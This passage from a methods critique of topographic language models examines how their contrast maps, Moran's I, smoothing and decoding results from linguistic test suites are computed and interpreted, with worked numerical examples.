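Every noun came with "the" and every verb with "to", so those two words alone are enough to separate the conditions. Rathi and colleagues therefore also tested TopoLM without them, and the clusters became more distinct. The conditions still differ in subject matter, so a patch that responds more strongly to the noun pairs may be responding to animals rather than to nouns.

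Moseley and Pulvermüller's materials (2014) address this problem by crossing word class with concreteness. They have 40 words of each type:

| | Concrete | Abstract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nouns | rice, goose | clue, guide |
| Verbs | knit, poke | heal, dwell |

If a map reflects word class itself, nouns and verbs should separate among abstract words as well as concrete ones. If they separate only among concrete words, the map more likely reflects the difference between objects and actions.

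The drawback is that the model receives each word alone, so the input doesn't show whether "guide" or "poke" is meant as a noun or a verb. This ambiguity may be more common among the abstract words, which would weaken their noun–verb contrast for reasons unrelated to meaning. Testing single words also can't show how a model handles word class in a sentence, where "the guide" and "to guide" are easy to tell apart.

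### Larger suites, in English and other languages

BLiMP is much larger than any of these sets. It has 67 types of minimal pair, with 1,000 pairs of each, grouped into 12 grammatical phenomena. Warstadt and colleagues generated the sentences from templates written by linguists, with a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. The two sentences in a pair have the same number of vocabulary items and differ in at most one. On a sample of the pairs, the majority judgement of 20 people agreed with the labels 96.4% of the time.

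Rathi and colleagues used BLiMP only to test TopoLM's behaviour, but researchers could also use it to make contrast maps. With 1,000 sentences per condition instead of 38, the diluted t of 1.7 in the earlier example would rise to almost 9. Such large samples also make tiny differences statistically significant, so a map would need to show the size of each unit's preference as well as its p-value.

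Kryvosheieva and colleagues provide evidence that suites of this size pick out units reliably. They split each set of 1,000 pairs in half and used each half separately to select the top 1% of units. On average across the models, the two selections shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the type of pair. When they assigned labels at random to acceptable sentences, the overlap was 1.03%, about what chance would produce.

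Some of this consistency could come from the templates. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP's sentences for having little structural variety and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge examples such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but point out that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible. That answers the objection about meaning, but a unit could still respond to a word or pattern that the template always puts in the grammatical sentence or always in the ungrammatical one. Testing the same units on sentences from another source helps. Kryvosheieva and colleagues did this for subject–verb agreement and one other phenomenon, and found significant overlap. *CausalGym* (2024) is another source, because it turns SyntaxGym's suites into templates that can generate many pairs.

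Comparable suites exist in other languages. RuBLiMP has 45 types of pair for Russian and SLING has 38 for Chinese, with 1,000 pairs of each type. MultiBLiMP, from 2025, includes pairs for subject–verb number agreement in 90 languages. BLiMP-NL for Dutch and TurBLiMP for Turkish appeared the same year. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) combines a grammatical and a conceptual set of minimal pairs in each of English, Chinese and German to compare form with meaning.

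Testing other languages would make it easier to separate agreement from particular words. Russian adjectives agree with nouns in gender, number and case, while Chinese nouns require a matching classifier, a word that depends on properties such as shape and animacy. A patch that responded to errors in English verbs, Russian adjective endings and Chinese classifiers could hardly be responding just to the words "is" and "are". It could still be responding to surprise, so the test would also need surprising but grammatical sentences in each language. TopoLM and the Topoformer learned from English text, so this test would require a topographic model trained on several languages.

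## Turning responses into a map and measuring it

Because Binhuraib and colleagues average each unit's activity over the tokens of a sentence, the Topoformer's animacy suite gives every unit 76 numbers, 38 for animate sentences and 38 for inanimate ones. A t-test then compares the two sets. The sign of t shows which condition the unit prefers, and p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two kinds of sentence did not really differ. The unit's selectivity score combines the two:

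$$\text{selectivity}=-\text{sign}(t)\,\log_{10}p.$$

A score of 2 means p = 0.01 with more activity for animate sentences, and −2 means the same p-value with more activity for inanimate ones. Colouring every position on the sheet by its unit's score produces the contrast map.

In the published maps of the final layer's keys, the colour scale runs from −10 to 10 for intactness and the three suites about meaning, but only from −2 to 2 for the four minimal-pair suites. The strongest colour therefore stands for a p-value of one in ten billion in the first group and one in a hundred in the second.

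### Why the score is not an effect size

Deb and colleagues write out the t statistic in a form that shows how it depends on the number of sentences. If the two conditions have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and $N_1$ and $N_2$ sentences, then

$$t=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2/N_1+\sigma_2^2/N_2}}.$$

More sentences make the denominator smaller. With $n$ sentences in each condition and equal standard deviations, t is the difference in standard deviations multiplied by $\sqrt{n/2}$. The same unit, with the same preference, gets very different scores from suites of different sizes:

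| Sentences per condition | t for a difference of 0.5 standard deviations | Selectivity score | Difference needed for a score of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 38 (a Topoformer suite) | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.61 standard deviations |
| 160 (the language localizer) | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 (one BLiMP type) | 11.2 | 27.5 | 0.12 |

Scores from suites of equal size are easier to compare, but even then a high score only means that a difference is reliable. Binhuraib and colleagues found that the Topoformer's keys had nearly the same average pattern of activity across units for animate and inanimate sentences. The animacy map looks vivid, but it shows small departures from that pattern.

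Topo-Omni is a more extreme example because its tests treat units, not sentences, as the observations. AlKhamissi and colleagues report a t of 28.1 for the units that prefer sentences to non-words, and 25.4 for the units that prefer questions about other people's false beliefs to questions about outdated photographs. The effect sizes, d′, were 1.39 and 0.15, a ninefold difference. Each test used about 600 units, but the spatial loss had trained neighbouring units to respond alike, so the number of independent observations must be much smaller. *Regional patterns of human cortex development correlate with underlying neurobiology* raises the same problem for brain maps, where standard p-values depend on a rather arbitrary number of points and on the similarity between nearby ones, while effect sizes remain interpretable.

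### Correcting for thousands of tests

TopoLM has 24 sheets of 784 units, or 18,816 in total. If none of them distinguished sentences from non-words, about 940 would still pass a test at the 5% level. Rathi and colleagues therefore control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the units that pass.

The method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$th of $m$ with a limit of $0.05\,k/m$. It finds the last p-value at or below its limit and accepts that unit and every unit before it. With five units, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. If the p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30, the first three units pass. Without a correction, the fourth would pass too. A stricter rule that divides 0.05 by the number of tests would accept only the first.

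Binhuraib and colleagues mention no such correction for their maps. On a sheet of 784 units with no real preferences, about eight on average would reach a score of 2 or −2 by chance. These would be scattered in an ordinary model, but neighbouring units on a smooth sheet have similar scores, so the false positives would cluster. Many maps would have none, and a few would have a patch that looks like a real preference.

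Rathi and colleagues start a cluster at the most selective unit in a layer, keep adding the most selective neighbouring unit until none passes the corrected threshold, and then look for the next cluster. They discard clusters of fewer than ten units. This minimum would remove most chance clusters from a scattered map, but fewer from a smooth one.

### The topography statistic

The topography statistic does not use a contrast at all. Binhuraib and colleagues record every unit's activity over a set of sentences and calculate the correlation $R_{ij}$ between each pair of units. If $D_{ij}$ is the straight-line distance between the pair, the statistic is

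$$t_{g,d}=r_s(-R_{ij},\,D_{ij})\quad\text{for all pairs with }D_{ij}<d,$$

where $r_s$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values. It is positive when units further apart tend to respond less alike. For the 16-layer model, the authors average it over nine maximum distances $d$, so that a pattern confined to close neighbours still counts.

The three units from the discussion of TopoLM's loss had correlations of 0.8 for A and B, 0.7 for B and C, and 0.1 for A and C. In the order A–B–C, the distances for those pairs are 1, 1 and 2, and the statistic is 0.87. In the order A–C–B, it is −0.87. Like TopoLM's loss, the statistic measures how consistently similarity falls with distance, but not how similar neighbours are.

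### Moran's I

Moran's I measures the smoothness of one particular map. Let $x_i$ be the value at position $i$, such as a t value, and $\bar x$ the average over all $N$ positions. Set $w_{ij}$ to 1 if positions $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and to 0 otherwise, and let $W$ be the sum of all the $w_{ij}$. Then

$$I=\frac{N}{W}\cdot\frac{\sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}(x_i-\bar x)(x_j-\bar x)}{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2}.$$

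The product for two neighbours in the numerator is positive when their values are both above or both below the average. Rathi and colleagues count diagonally adjacent positions as neighbours, so a position away from the edge has eight.

Consider a 4 by 4 grid with +1 everywhere in the left half and −1 in the right half. The grid has 12 horizontal, 12 vertical and 18 diagonal pairs of neighbours, 42 in all. The average is 0 and every squared value is 1, so I is just the average product over the 42 pairs. Ten pairs cross the middle and have a product of −1, and the other 32 have a product of +1:

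$$I=\frac{32-10}{42}\approx0.52.$$

On a checkerboard, the 24 horizontal and vertical pairs have opposite values and the 18 diagonal pairs have matching values, so I is (18 − 24)/42, or about −0.14. If diagonal pairs were not counted, I would be −1. A random arrangement gives −1/(N − 1) on average, which is −0.07 on this grid and almost 0 on a sheet of 784 units.

The value also depends on how finely the grid divides the patches. A 28 by 28 sheet with the same two halves has an I of 0.94, because a much smaller share of neighbouring pairs straddles the border. The brain maps that Rathi and colleagues compare with TopoLM have 32,492 points with six neighbours each, so the same layout of patches would score differently in the model and the brain.

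Multiplying every value on a map by 0.01 leaves Moran's I unchanged, so a map of negligible preferences can score as high as a map of strong ones. The Topoformer's map for concrete nouns and verbs, for example, reached 0.60 without a single significant unit. A map can also score well without a contrast between conditions. *Beyond topography* (2025) applied Moran's I to the activity that individual images produced in topographic vision models. In one of the paper's two types of trained model, the value was consistently positive and rose with the strength of the spatial constraint.

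Researchers often compare a map's smoothness with that of a map from a model trained without the spatial constraint. *Topographic Constraints Shape Brain-Like Component Structure in Auditory Models* (2025), for example, calculated Moran's I for maps that contrast speech or music with other sounds, at several strengths of constraint. This comparison measures how much smoothness the constraint adds, but not whether that smoothness is specific to speech or would appear for any contrast on the same sheet.

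### Readout smoothing

A voxel, the smallest volume a brain scanner records, pools the activity of many neurons. To imitate this, Rathi and colleagues blur the model's activity over nearby units before they run the t-tests. The weights follow a bell curve, with a horizontal or vertical neighbour getting half the weight of the central unit, a diagonal neighbour a quarter, and a unit two steps away in a straight line a sixteenth. Once the weights are scaled to add up to one, the central unit contributes only about 22% of each simulated measurement.

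After blurring, adjacent measurements draw on many of the same units, which raises Moran's I for almost any map. For completely random activity, the expected correlation is about 0.70 between horizontal or vertical neighbours and 0.50 between diagonal ones, which averages to a Moran's I of about 0.60. Rathi and colleagues report the same value for the blurred noun–verb maps of their control model, so the baseline for blurred maps is roughly 0.60, not zero.

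Blurring also changes which units pass the t-test. Inside a patch of noun-preferring units, it preserves the shared preference and averages out some of the unrelated variation. Where noun-preferring and verb-preferring units are mixed together, it cancels part of the preference. Blurring can therefore increase the number of significant positions in a topographic model and reduce it in the control, even if their units were equally selective beforehand.

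Blurring is reasonable when comparing a model with a scan, provided the control is blurred in the same way. The unblurred map is better for studying how the model itself is organised. Binhuraib and colleagues did not blur their brain data, so that blurring could not account for the topography they found in it.

### Moran's I on islands of significant units

The Topoformer's maps were smooth but not statistically significant, so Rathi and colleagues calculated a second version of Moran's I. They included only "islands", connected groups of units with significant t values, and averaged over the islands regardless of size. If no unit is significant, the measure is undefined, as it was for the Topoformer on the concrete and abstract words.

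Restricting the measure to significant units stops a map of pure noise from scoring well, but very small islands create a problem that the paper doesn't discuss. Suppose the formula uses each island's own average. In an island of $n$ units that all touch one another, the deviations from the average sum to zero, which forces

$$I=-\frac{1}{n-1}$$

whatever the t values are. Two units give −1, three units in a corner shape give −0.5, and a 2 by 2 block gives −0.33. Rathi and colleagues report an island value of −0.51 for the Topoformer's unblurred noun–verb map and describe negative values as dispersion, meaning that high and low values alternate. A map whose islands contained only two to four units could produce that number without any alternation. The paper does not give the islands' sizes, so it is hard to tell.

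A large island's own value can also be misleadingly low. If every unit in the island has a t value of about 5, with small random differences between units, the island's own value is close to zero even though the island is real. It is high only if t varies smoothly within the island, for instance by rising towards the middle.

### Any two groups of sentences give a smooth map

If neighbouring units respond alike, the map of almost any contrast is smooth, including contrasts between sentences grouped at random. This problem follows from the definitions alone, but neither Binhuraib and colleagues nor Rathi and colleagues raise it.

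Let $a_i(s)$ be the activity of unit $i$ for sentence $s$. Divide $2n$ sentences at random into two equal groups, and let $D_i$ be the difference between the unit's average activity in the two groups. For a second unit $j$, the covariance of $D_i$ and $D_j$ over all possible divisions is

$$\text{cov}(D_i,D_j)=\frac{2}{n}\,\text{cov}(a_i,a_j).$$

The factor $2/n$ is the same for every pair of units and cancels when we turn covariances into correlations, so

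$$\text{corr}(D_i,D_j)=\text{corr}(a_i,a_j).$$

If two units' responses to ordinary sentences have a correlation of 0.8, their differences on a random, meaningless contrast will also have a correlation of 0.8. The spatial loss trains the correlation between responses, and a contrast map shows one draw of the differences. If distant units are unrelated on average, the Moran's I of a random contrast will therefore be close to the average correlation between neighbours. Dividing each difference by its standard error to get t, and converting t to a selectivity score, has little effect on this result.

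A 4 by 4 sheet is enough to see it. Suppose each quarter of the sheet contains four units that respond identically, and four sentences produce these activities:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence 1 | 4 | −2 | 2 | −4 |
| Sentence 2 | −1 | −3 | 3 | 1 |
| Sentence 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| Sentence 4 | −1 | 3 | −3 | 1 |

Sentences 1 and 2 are about animals, and sentences 3 and 4 are about tools. Four sentences can form two pairs in three ways, only one of which corresponds to animacy:

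| Contrast | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Moran's I |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 against 3 and 4 (animacy) | 0.5 | −5.5 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 0.52 |
| 1 and 3 against 2 and 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −4.5 | 0.52 |
| 1 and 4 against 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.52 |

All three maps have the same Moran's I, 0.52, because every row of activities mixes a left–right pattern and a top–bottom pattern. Each pattern has a Moran's I of 0.52 on its own, and so does any mixture of the two. A real sheet has more patterns, so Moran's I would vary across its random contrasts, but around a positive value.

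Shuffling the positions of the 16 units would bring the average Moran's I down to −0.07. Compared with that baseline, the animacy map is far smoother than chance, but so are the maps of the two meaningless contrasts.

### Shuffling labels instead of positions

*Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) explains that the hypothesis a shuffle tests depends on what the shuffle keeps fixed. Shuffling the units' positions keeps each unit's preference but destroys the smoothness, so it tests whether the sheet is smooth. Shuffling the labels "animate" and "inanimate" among the sentences keeps the units, their positions and their correlations, and destroys only the link with animacy, so it tests that link.

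A useful test would shuffle the sentence labels several thousand times, recompute the map each time, and record the largest cluster of units beyond a fixed t value. If the true labels produce a larger cluster than 95% of the shuffles, the two sets of sentences differ by more than arbitrary sets do. Recording only the largest cluster from each shuffle also corrects for the number of units tested. For minimal pairs, the shuffle should swap labels only within each pair. Comparing Moran's I for the true labels with its values for the same shuffles would show whether the model arranges the true contrast more smoothly than arbitrary differences between sentences.

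Passing the test would not show whether the map follows animacy or topic, because shuffling the labels breaks their link with both.

Brain imaging has the same problem. *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015) compared groups that did not really differ and found that false significant clusters were more common where the difference maps were smoother. *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation through random rotation* points out that when two brain maps are correlated, ignoring the smoothness within each map makes accidental matches look meaningful.

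Binhuraib and colleagues ran a shuffling test on brain scans, comparing the topography statistic in each language region with its values in 100 versions where the voxels' positions were shuffled. Every language region was significantly smooth, but so was a control region made up of movement areas. Since movement areas also pass the test during sentence reading, it can establish smoothness but hardly linguistic organisation.

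Neither they nor Rathi and colleagues report shuffling sentence labels for a model's contrast map. The t-tests on individual units address part of the question, because a random contrast should produce few significant units after correction. The Topoformer's noun–verb maps were smooth but failed that check. Rathi and colleagues also compared concrete with abstract words on the same TopoLM sheets and found much stronger noun–verb clustering for the concrete words. That gap would not be expected from a uniformly smooth sheet, but neighbouring units may simply respond more alike to concrete words in general. Shuffling labels within each set would show whether they do.

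AlKhamissi and colleagues used a different safeguard for Topo-Omni's visual regions. They selected units using half of the stimulus runs and measured those units' responses in the other half. A preference that arose by chance should mostly disappear in the second half, so this protects against false selectivity, but it doesn't test how the units are arranged.

The closest published example of label shuffling comes from outside language. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) examined maps from TRIBE, a model that predicts brain responses. For the map of preferred sound frequency, the author shuffled the frequency-band labels. The author also rotated maps around a spherical model of the cortex, which preserves their smoothness but breaks their alignment with known anatomy. To check the method, the author confirmed that the analysis detected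 a planted map and reported no map when there was none. A similar audit could be run on TopoLM or the Topoformer without retraining.

### Decoding

Decoding tests whether a classifier can distinguish the two conditions using the activity of all the units together. Binhuraib and colleagues use principal component analysis to reduce the activity of the Topoformer's final keys to its 50 main patterns of variation. They then train a logistic regression on 80% of the sentences and test it on the rest. The regression gives each pattern a weight and adds up the results.

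With 76 sentences, that leaves about 60 for training and 16 for testing. When each sentence is described by 50 numbers, a weighted sum can separate 60 sentences perfectly under practically any labelling, so accuracy on the training sentences is uninformative. The 16 test sentences allow only a coarse measurement. A classifier that guesses would get 11 or more right about one time in ten, and it takes 12 (75%) to beat guessing at the 5% level. Repeating the split many times would make better use of the data, and shuffling the labels would show what accuracy to expect by chance.

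Both sentences in a minimal pair need to be in the same set, either training or test. Suppose "The authors that hurt the senator are good" is in the training set and its partner with "is" is in the test set. The model's activity is nearly identical for both, so the classifier will tend to give the second sentence the first one's label, which is wrong. Accuracy can then fall well below 50%. This may be why one of the Topoformer's published accuracies is only about 18%. Binhuraib and colleagues attribute that figure to overfitting, and they don't say whether they kept pairs together.

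Decoding does not use the units' positions. Reordering the units reorders the weights in each principal component but leaves every sentence's 50 numbers the same, so the classifier makes identical predictions. A control model with scattered units can therefore match a topographic model's accuracy, so high accuracy is not evidence for the map.

A classifier can also find information that a contrast map doesn't show. Suppose two neighbouring units have activities of (5, 4), (2, 1) and (9, 8) for three plural sentences, and (4, 5), (1, 2) and (8, 9) for three singular ones. Each unit's average differs by only 1 between the conditions, but its activity varies by up to 7 within each condition, so neither unit is significantly selective and both would look pale on the map. However, the first unit is more active than the second for every plural sentence and less active for every singular one, so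 a classifier that subtracts one from the other makes no mistakes. A spatial loss would still leave the two units side by side, because their correlation is 0.94.

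## What Topoformer's maps show for meaning and for grammar

Binhuraib and colleagues ran all eight suites through the 16-layer Topoformer and mapped the keys of its last layer. They found strong selectivity and successful decoding for animacy, concreteness, visual versus motor meaning, and intactness. Selectivity was weak and decoding poorer for semantic acceptability and the three grammatical suites.

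The published maps make this gap look smaller than it is, because their colour scale ends at a score of 10 for the strong group and 2 for the weak one. A score of 10 corresponds to a difference of about 1.7 standard deviations between conditions, and a score of 2 to about 0.6. In their 2024 conference paper, Binhuraib and colleagues print the concreteness and agreement maps with a single colour bar from −10 to 10, and conclude that the model's topography is sensitive to concreteness but not to agreement.

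### Sixteen test sentences

The decoding accuracies come from only 16 test sentences per suite. Each accuracy below matches a whole number of correct answers out of 16, provided that 18.75% and 43.75% were truncated to 18% and 43% instead of rounded.

| Suite | Model | Classifier | Accuracy | Correct out of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concreteness | Topoformer | Not named | 93.75% | 15 |
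| Agreement | Topoformer | Not named | 50% | 8 |
| Reflexive licensing | Topoformer | Logistic regression | About 18% | 3 |
| Reflexive licensing | Topoformer | Ridge | 31% | 5 |
| Reflexive licensing | Control | Ridge | 43% | 7 |
| Agreement | Control | Ridge | 50% | 8 |

A ridge classifier also gives each pattern of activity a weight and adds up the results, but it penalises large weights.

The concreteness result is clearly better than guessing, which would produce 15 or more correct answers about once in 4,000 attempts. The true accuracy is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 70% to almost 100%. For agreement, 8 correct answers are compatible with any true accuracy between about 25% and 75%, so a classifier might still be able to detect agreement errors moderately well.

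### The control model decodes about as well

The single-head control model's maps have no visible order, but its decoding accuracies are similar to the Topoformer's. Binhuraib and colleagues take this to mean that both models contain the information but arrange it differently.

That reading is reasonable, since decoding ignores where the units are. But 16 sentences are too few to show that two models are equally good. On licensing, the ridge classifiers differed by 12 percentage points, a gap of only two sentences. If one model's true accuracy were 90% and the other's 80%, a single test of this size would usually miss the difference.

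The control, an ordinary model, also separates sentences about animals from sentences about objects, so the Topoformer's spatial devices did not create that distinction. They may still have changed how many units are selective, or how strongly. Binhuraib and colleagues do not report the number of selective units in either model, although the same t-tests would provide it.

The Topoformer paper also notes that its maps differ from one contrast to another, and infers that different distinctions in meaning have different spatial patterns. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two arbitrary ways of dividing the same sentences would also give two different smooth maps. A better test would divide the animacy suite in half and draw a map from each half. If the two animacy maps resembled each other much more than either resembled the concreteness map, the pattern would at least reflect the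 suite rather than a chance selection of sentences.

### Small deviations from a shared pattern

Animate and inanimate sentences produce similar patterns of activity across the sheet, even though a map may show a red area for one and a blue area for the other. When Binhuraib and colleagues averaged each unit's activity over the sentences in each condition, the two resulting patterns were highly correlated for both animacy and concreteness. On the animacy suite, they found the same in the control model and in all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a widely available model that turns sentences into vectors.

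High correlation and strong selectivity are compatible because units differ far more from each other than from one condition to the next. Consider four units:

| Unit | Average for animate sentences | Average for inanimate sentences | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8.0 | 8.3 | −0.3 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| C | −3.0 | −2.7 | −0.3 |
| D | 5.0 | 4.7 | 0.3 |

The two columns of averages have a correlation of 0.997. But if each unit's activity varies between sentences with a standard deviation of 0.3, each unit's two averages differ by a full standard deviation. With 38 sentences per condition, t and the selectivity score are both about 4.4. The map would show units B and D as clearly selective for animate sentences, and A and C for inanimate ones.

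Unit A is the most active of the four for both kinds of sentence, but the map colours it as "inanimate" because the colour shows only a small deviation from the unit's usual activity. A patch on the Topoformer's animacy map is therefore unlike a face patch in the brain, if we think of a face patch as tissue that is active for faces and quiet for most other things.

Averaging over tokens may explain some of the overlap. Most English sentences contain words such as "the" and end with a full stop, so many of the averaged tokens have nothing to do with animals or objects. A map based only on the nouns might show larger differences.

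Binhuraib and colleagues say that the dimensions along which the Topoformer is organised were not easy to interpret, and they connect the overlap with the problem of units that respond to several unrelated things. They think the two-dimensional picture mainly makes selectivity easier to see, and they suggest combining topography with methods that extract features with a single meaning.

### An average key does not affect attention

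The choice of keys creates a further difficulty, which follows from the attention equation but does not appear in the Topoformer paper. Let $\bar k$ be the average of a sentence's keys over its tokens. The score between tokens $i$ and $j$, before scaling, splits into two parts:

$$q_iMk_j^{\top}=q_iM\bar k^{\top}+q_iM(k_j-\bar k)^{\top}.$$

The part that contains $\bar k$ is the same for every token $j$. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score leaves the weights unchanged. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 produce weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do scores of 7, 6 and 5. The average key therefore has no effect on attention, which depends only on how each token's key deviates from that average.

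The contrast maps are based on each sentence's average key. If we subtracted that average from the keys of all the sentence's tokens, every contrast map for the last layer's keys would disappear, but the model would make exactly the same predictions. The decoding results for these keys have the same limitation, because the classifier also uses the averages.

The maps may still reflect something the model uses. A unit that responds to animal words raises the average key in a sentence about a gnu. It also makes the key for "gnu" differ from the keys for the other words, and attention can use that difference. But a unit whose activity rises equally at every token, and so has no effect on attention, can produce the same average.

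Maps of the queries would be safer for this purpose than maps of the keys. The keys seemed a good choice because their learned topography is among the clearest in the model, but the queries' topography is about as strong and their average doesn't cancel. The average attention output doesn't cancel either, and it has the advantage of passing directly into the rest of the model. Another option is to keep the keys and compare activity at particular words instead of averaging.

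### Why licensing fell below chance

The 18% accuracy on reflexive licensing is well below the roughly 50% expected from a classifier that has learned nothing. Guessing would give 3 or fewer correct answers out of 16 about 1.1% of the time. But there are eight classifiers, one for each of four minimal-pair suites in each of two models, and if all eight were guessing independently, at least one would do this badly about 8% of the time. Chance is therefore a possible but not very likely explanation.

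Binhuraib and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to overfitting, meaning that the classifier learned peculiarities of the training sentences that do not carry over to new ones. They point out that accuracy rose to 31% with the ridge classifier, which penalises large weights and so is less able to fit such peculiarities. The classifier almost certainly did overfit, since it had 50 numbers for each of only 60 training sentences. But overfitting alone should lower accuracy only to about 50%, because accidental patterns in the training sentences help on new sentences as often as they hurt. Accuracy well below 50% requires the test sentences to be related to the training sentences in a misleading way.

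One possible source, which Binhuraib and colleagues do not consider, is a train-test split that separates the two sentences of a minimal pair. The classifier would then have already learned the opposite label for a near-copy of the test sentence.

A small model makes the effect concrete. Suppose that each pair has its own pattern of activity with a size of 10, unrelated to the patterns of other pairs. Every matched sentence, such as "The authors that liked the senator hurt themselves", also has a shift of 1 in some common direction. Every mismatched sentence has the same shift in the opposite direction. A simple classifier adds up the activity of the matched training sentences and subtracts that of the mismatched ones. It then labels a new sentence "matched" if the dot product of its activity with this total is positive. For a mismatched test sentence, the calculation depends on where its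 partner is:

| | Partner in the training set | Partner also in the test set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the pair's own pattern | +100 | 0 |
| From the common shift | −60 | −60 |
| Total | +40 | −60 |
| Classifier's label | Matched (wrong) | Mismatched (right) |

The −60 comes from the 60 training sentences, which each contribute 1 towards the right answer. The partner contributes 100 towards the wrong one. The activity contains a perfectly consistent signal of grammatical mismatch in both cases, and only the split determines whether the classifier gets the sentence right. Logistic regression gives some training sentences more weight than others, so the exact numbers would differ, but the partner would still count towards the wrong answer.

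In a random split, each test sentence has an 80% chance of having its partner in the training set, so this would be true of about 13 of the 16 test sentences. If the classifier got all of those wrong and gave both sentences in each remaining pair the same label, its accuracy would average 10%, not far below the reported 18%.

The risk depends on how the sentences were ordered, and the paper describes the split only as "fixed". If the list had all the matched sentences first and then all the mismatched ones, holding out the last 16 without shuffling would leave all their partners in the training set. If partners were adjacent, the same procedure would keep them together, and this explanation would fail.

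The agreement suite complicates this explanation, because it has the same paired design but its accuracy was 50% in both models. The Topoformer may carry a stronger signal for agreement than for reflexives, which roughly cancels the pull from the partners. In the small model, the signal and the pull balance when a pair's own pattern is about 7.7 times the size of the shift. Accuracy could therefore be 50% even if the Topoformer carries information about agreement. With 16 sentences, the result could also be chance.

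Most of this could be settled by keeping pairs together, which means leaving out one pair at a time, training the classifier on the other 37, and repeating this for all 38 pairs. If accuracy on licensing rose to about 50%, splitting the pairs would explain the original result, and the averaged keys would contain no mismatch signal that this classifier can find. If accuracy rose well above 50%, the keys would contain such a signal that was not visible in the published figure. If it stayed far below 50%, that would count against the explanation from pairs. The test would require no new training of the language model, because the activity already exists.

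### Meaning and grammar, or many words and one word

On their conference poster, Binhuraib and colleagues label the two kinds of comparison "semantic contrasts" and "minimal pair syntax contrasts". A reader could easily conclude that the Topoformer organises meaning but not grammar. The labels, however, combine what a suite tests with how it tests it. Sorting the suites by both gives a different picture:

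| | Meaning | Grammar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditions differ throughout the sentence | Animacy, concreteness, visual or motor meaning: **strong** | Intactness, which also disrupts meaning: **strong** |
| Conditions differ in one word | Semantic acceptability: **weak** | Agreement, reflexive licensing, garden path: **weak** |

The suite's design predicts every result in the table better than whether it tests meaning or grammar. Semantic acceptability is about meaning, but its map is as weak as the grammatical ones. Binhuraib and colleagues expected weaker effects for the minimal pairs because they are much more closely matched. Averaging over tokens also dilutes any response confined to one changed word.

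Scrambling a sentence keeps its words, so the average of the word vectors that enter the model is nearly the same for intact and scrambled sentences. A classifier could not separate the two conditions from those averages, so the model must have used word order to make the last layer's keys differ. The strong intactness result therefore shows that the model has some sensitivity to the form of a sentence, though not specifically to its grammar.

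By contrast, a classifier might succeed on the animacy suite from vocabulary alone, since words like "gnu" and "galloped" identify the condition. Training the same classifier on the word vectors that enter the first layer would show how much of the decoding depends on the model's processing. Another useful baseline would be an untrained Topoformer, which Binhuraib and colleagues used in their comparison with brain scans but report no results for on the eight suites.

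The grammatical suites may also be harder than the others because they can require the model to compare two words, which animacy does not. If a suite has equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, "himself" and "themselves" appear equally often in matched and mismatched sentences. No weighted sum of the words can then separate the two conditions, so the classifier succeeds only if the model has already compared the reflexive with its subject and recorded the result in its activity.

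Weak maps also don't show that a model lacks grammatical knowledge. Hanna and Mueller (2025), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, note that language models often handle phenomena from agreement to the licensing of negative polarity items (words such as "any" that usually need a negation or a question). Their paper is about left-to-right models, but the Topoformer also learned something about grammar that fine-tuning could use, since its CoLA score was well above the zero expected from guessing.

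The weak maps would be easier to interpret alongside a behavioural test, such as hiding the verb in "The authors that hurt the senator are good" and checking whether the Topoformer gives "are" a higher probability than "is". Binhuraib and colleagues report no such test. If the model failed, there would be little reason to expect an agreement map. If it passed, the relevant activity might appear only at the verb and fade when averaged, or it might be in another layer, since the published contrast maps cover only one of the large model's 64 sheets.

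To compare meaning and grammar fairly, a study should test both with sentences of equal length, in pairs that differ in one word at the same position, and record activity at the same place. For example, animacy pairs could change only the subject noun, and number pairs could change only whether that noun is singular or plural, with a past-tense verb such as "stood", which has the same form for both. If animacy still produced a much stronger map than number in the Topoformer, the difference would need an explanation other than how the two were tested.

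## Clusters for language, nouns and verbs, and the comparison with the human brain

The eight suites used to test the Topoformer had no matching brain scans. Rathi and colleagues tested TopoLM with materials from published brain-imaging studies, so its maps can be compared with results from people. They first used the language localizer, which contrasts sentences with strings of non-words, and then tested nouns and verbs.

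### Several language clusters with one response profile

In people, the localizer picks out several areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes. These areas respond to new material in much the same way. Ordinary sentences produce the strongest response and scrambled non-words the weakest, with scrambled real words and Jabberwocky sentences in between.

TopoLM reproduced part of the human pattern. It formed several language-selective clusters, most with similar response profiles. Ordinary sentences produced more activity than Jabberwocky sentences or scrambled non-words, but not more than scrambled real words. The control model's language-selective units, taken together, did not match the human ranking either, so Rathi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to transformers in general rather than to the spatial loss.

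The response measure may also contribute. A cluster's response is the average absolute activity of its units, which ignores minus signs. An ordinary t-test would classify a unit whose activity rises from −3 for non-words to −1 for sentences as preferring sentences, but its absolute response falls from 3 to 1. If the clusters contain many such units, the ranking of the four conditions is hard to interpret.

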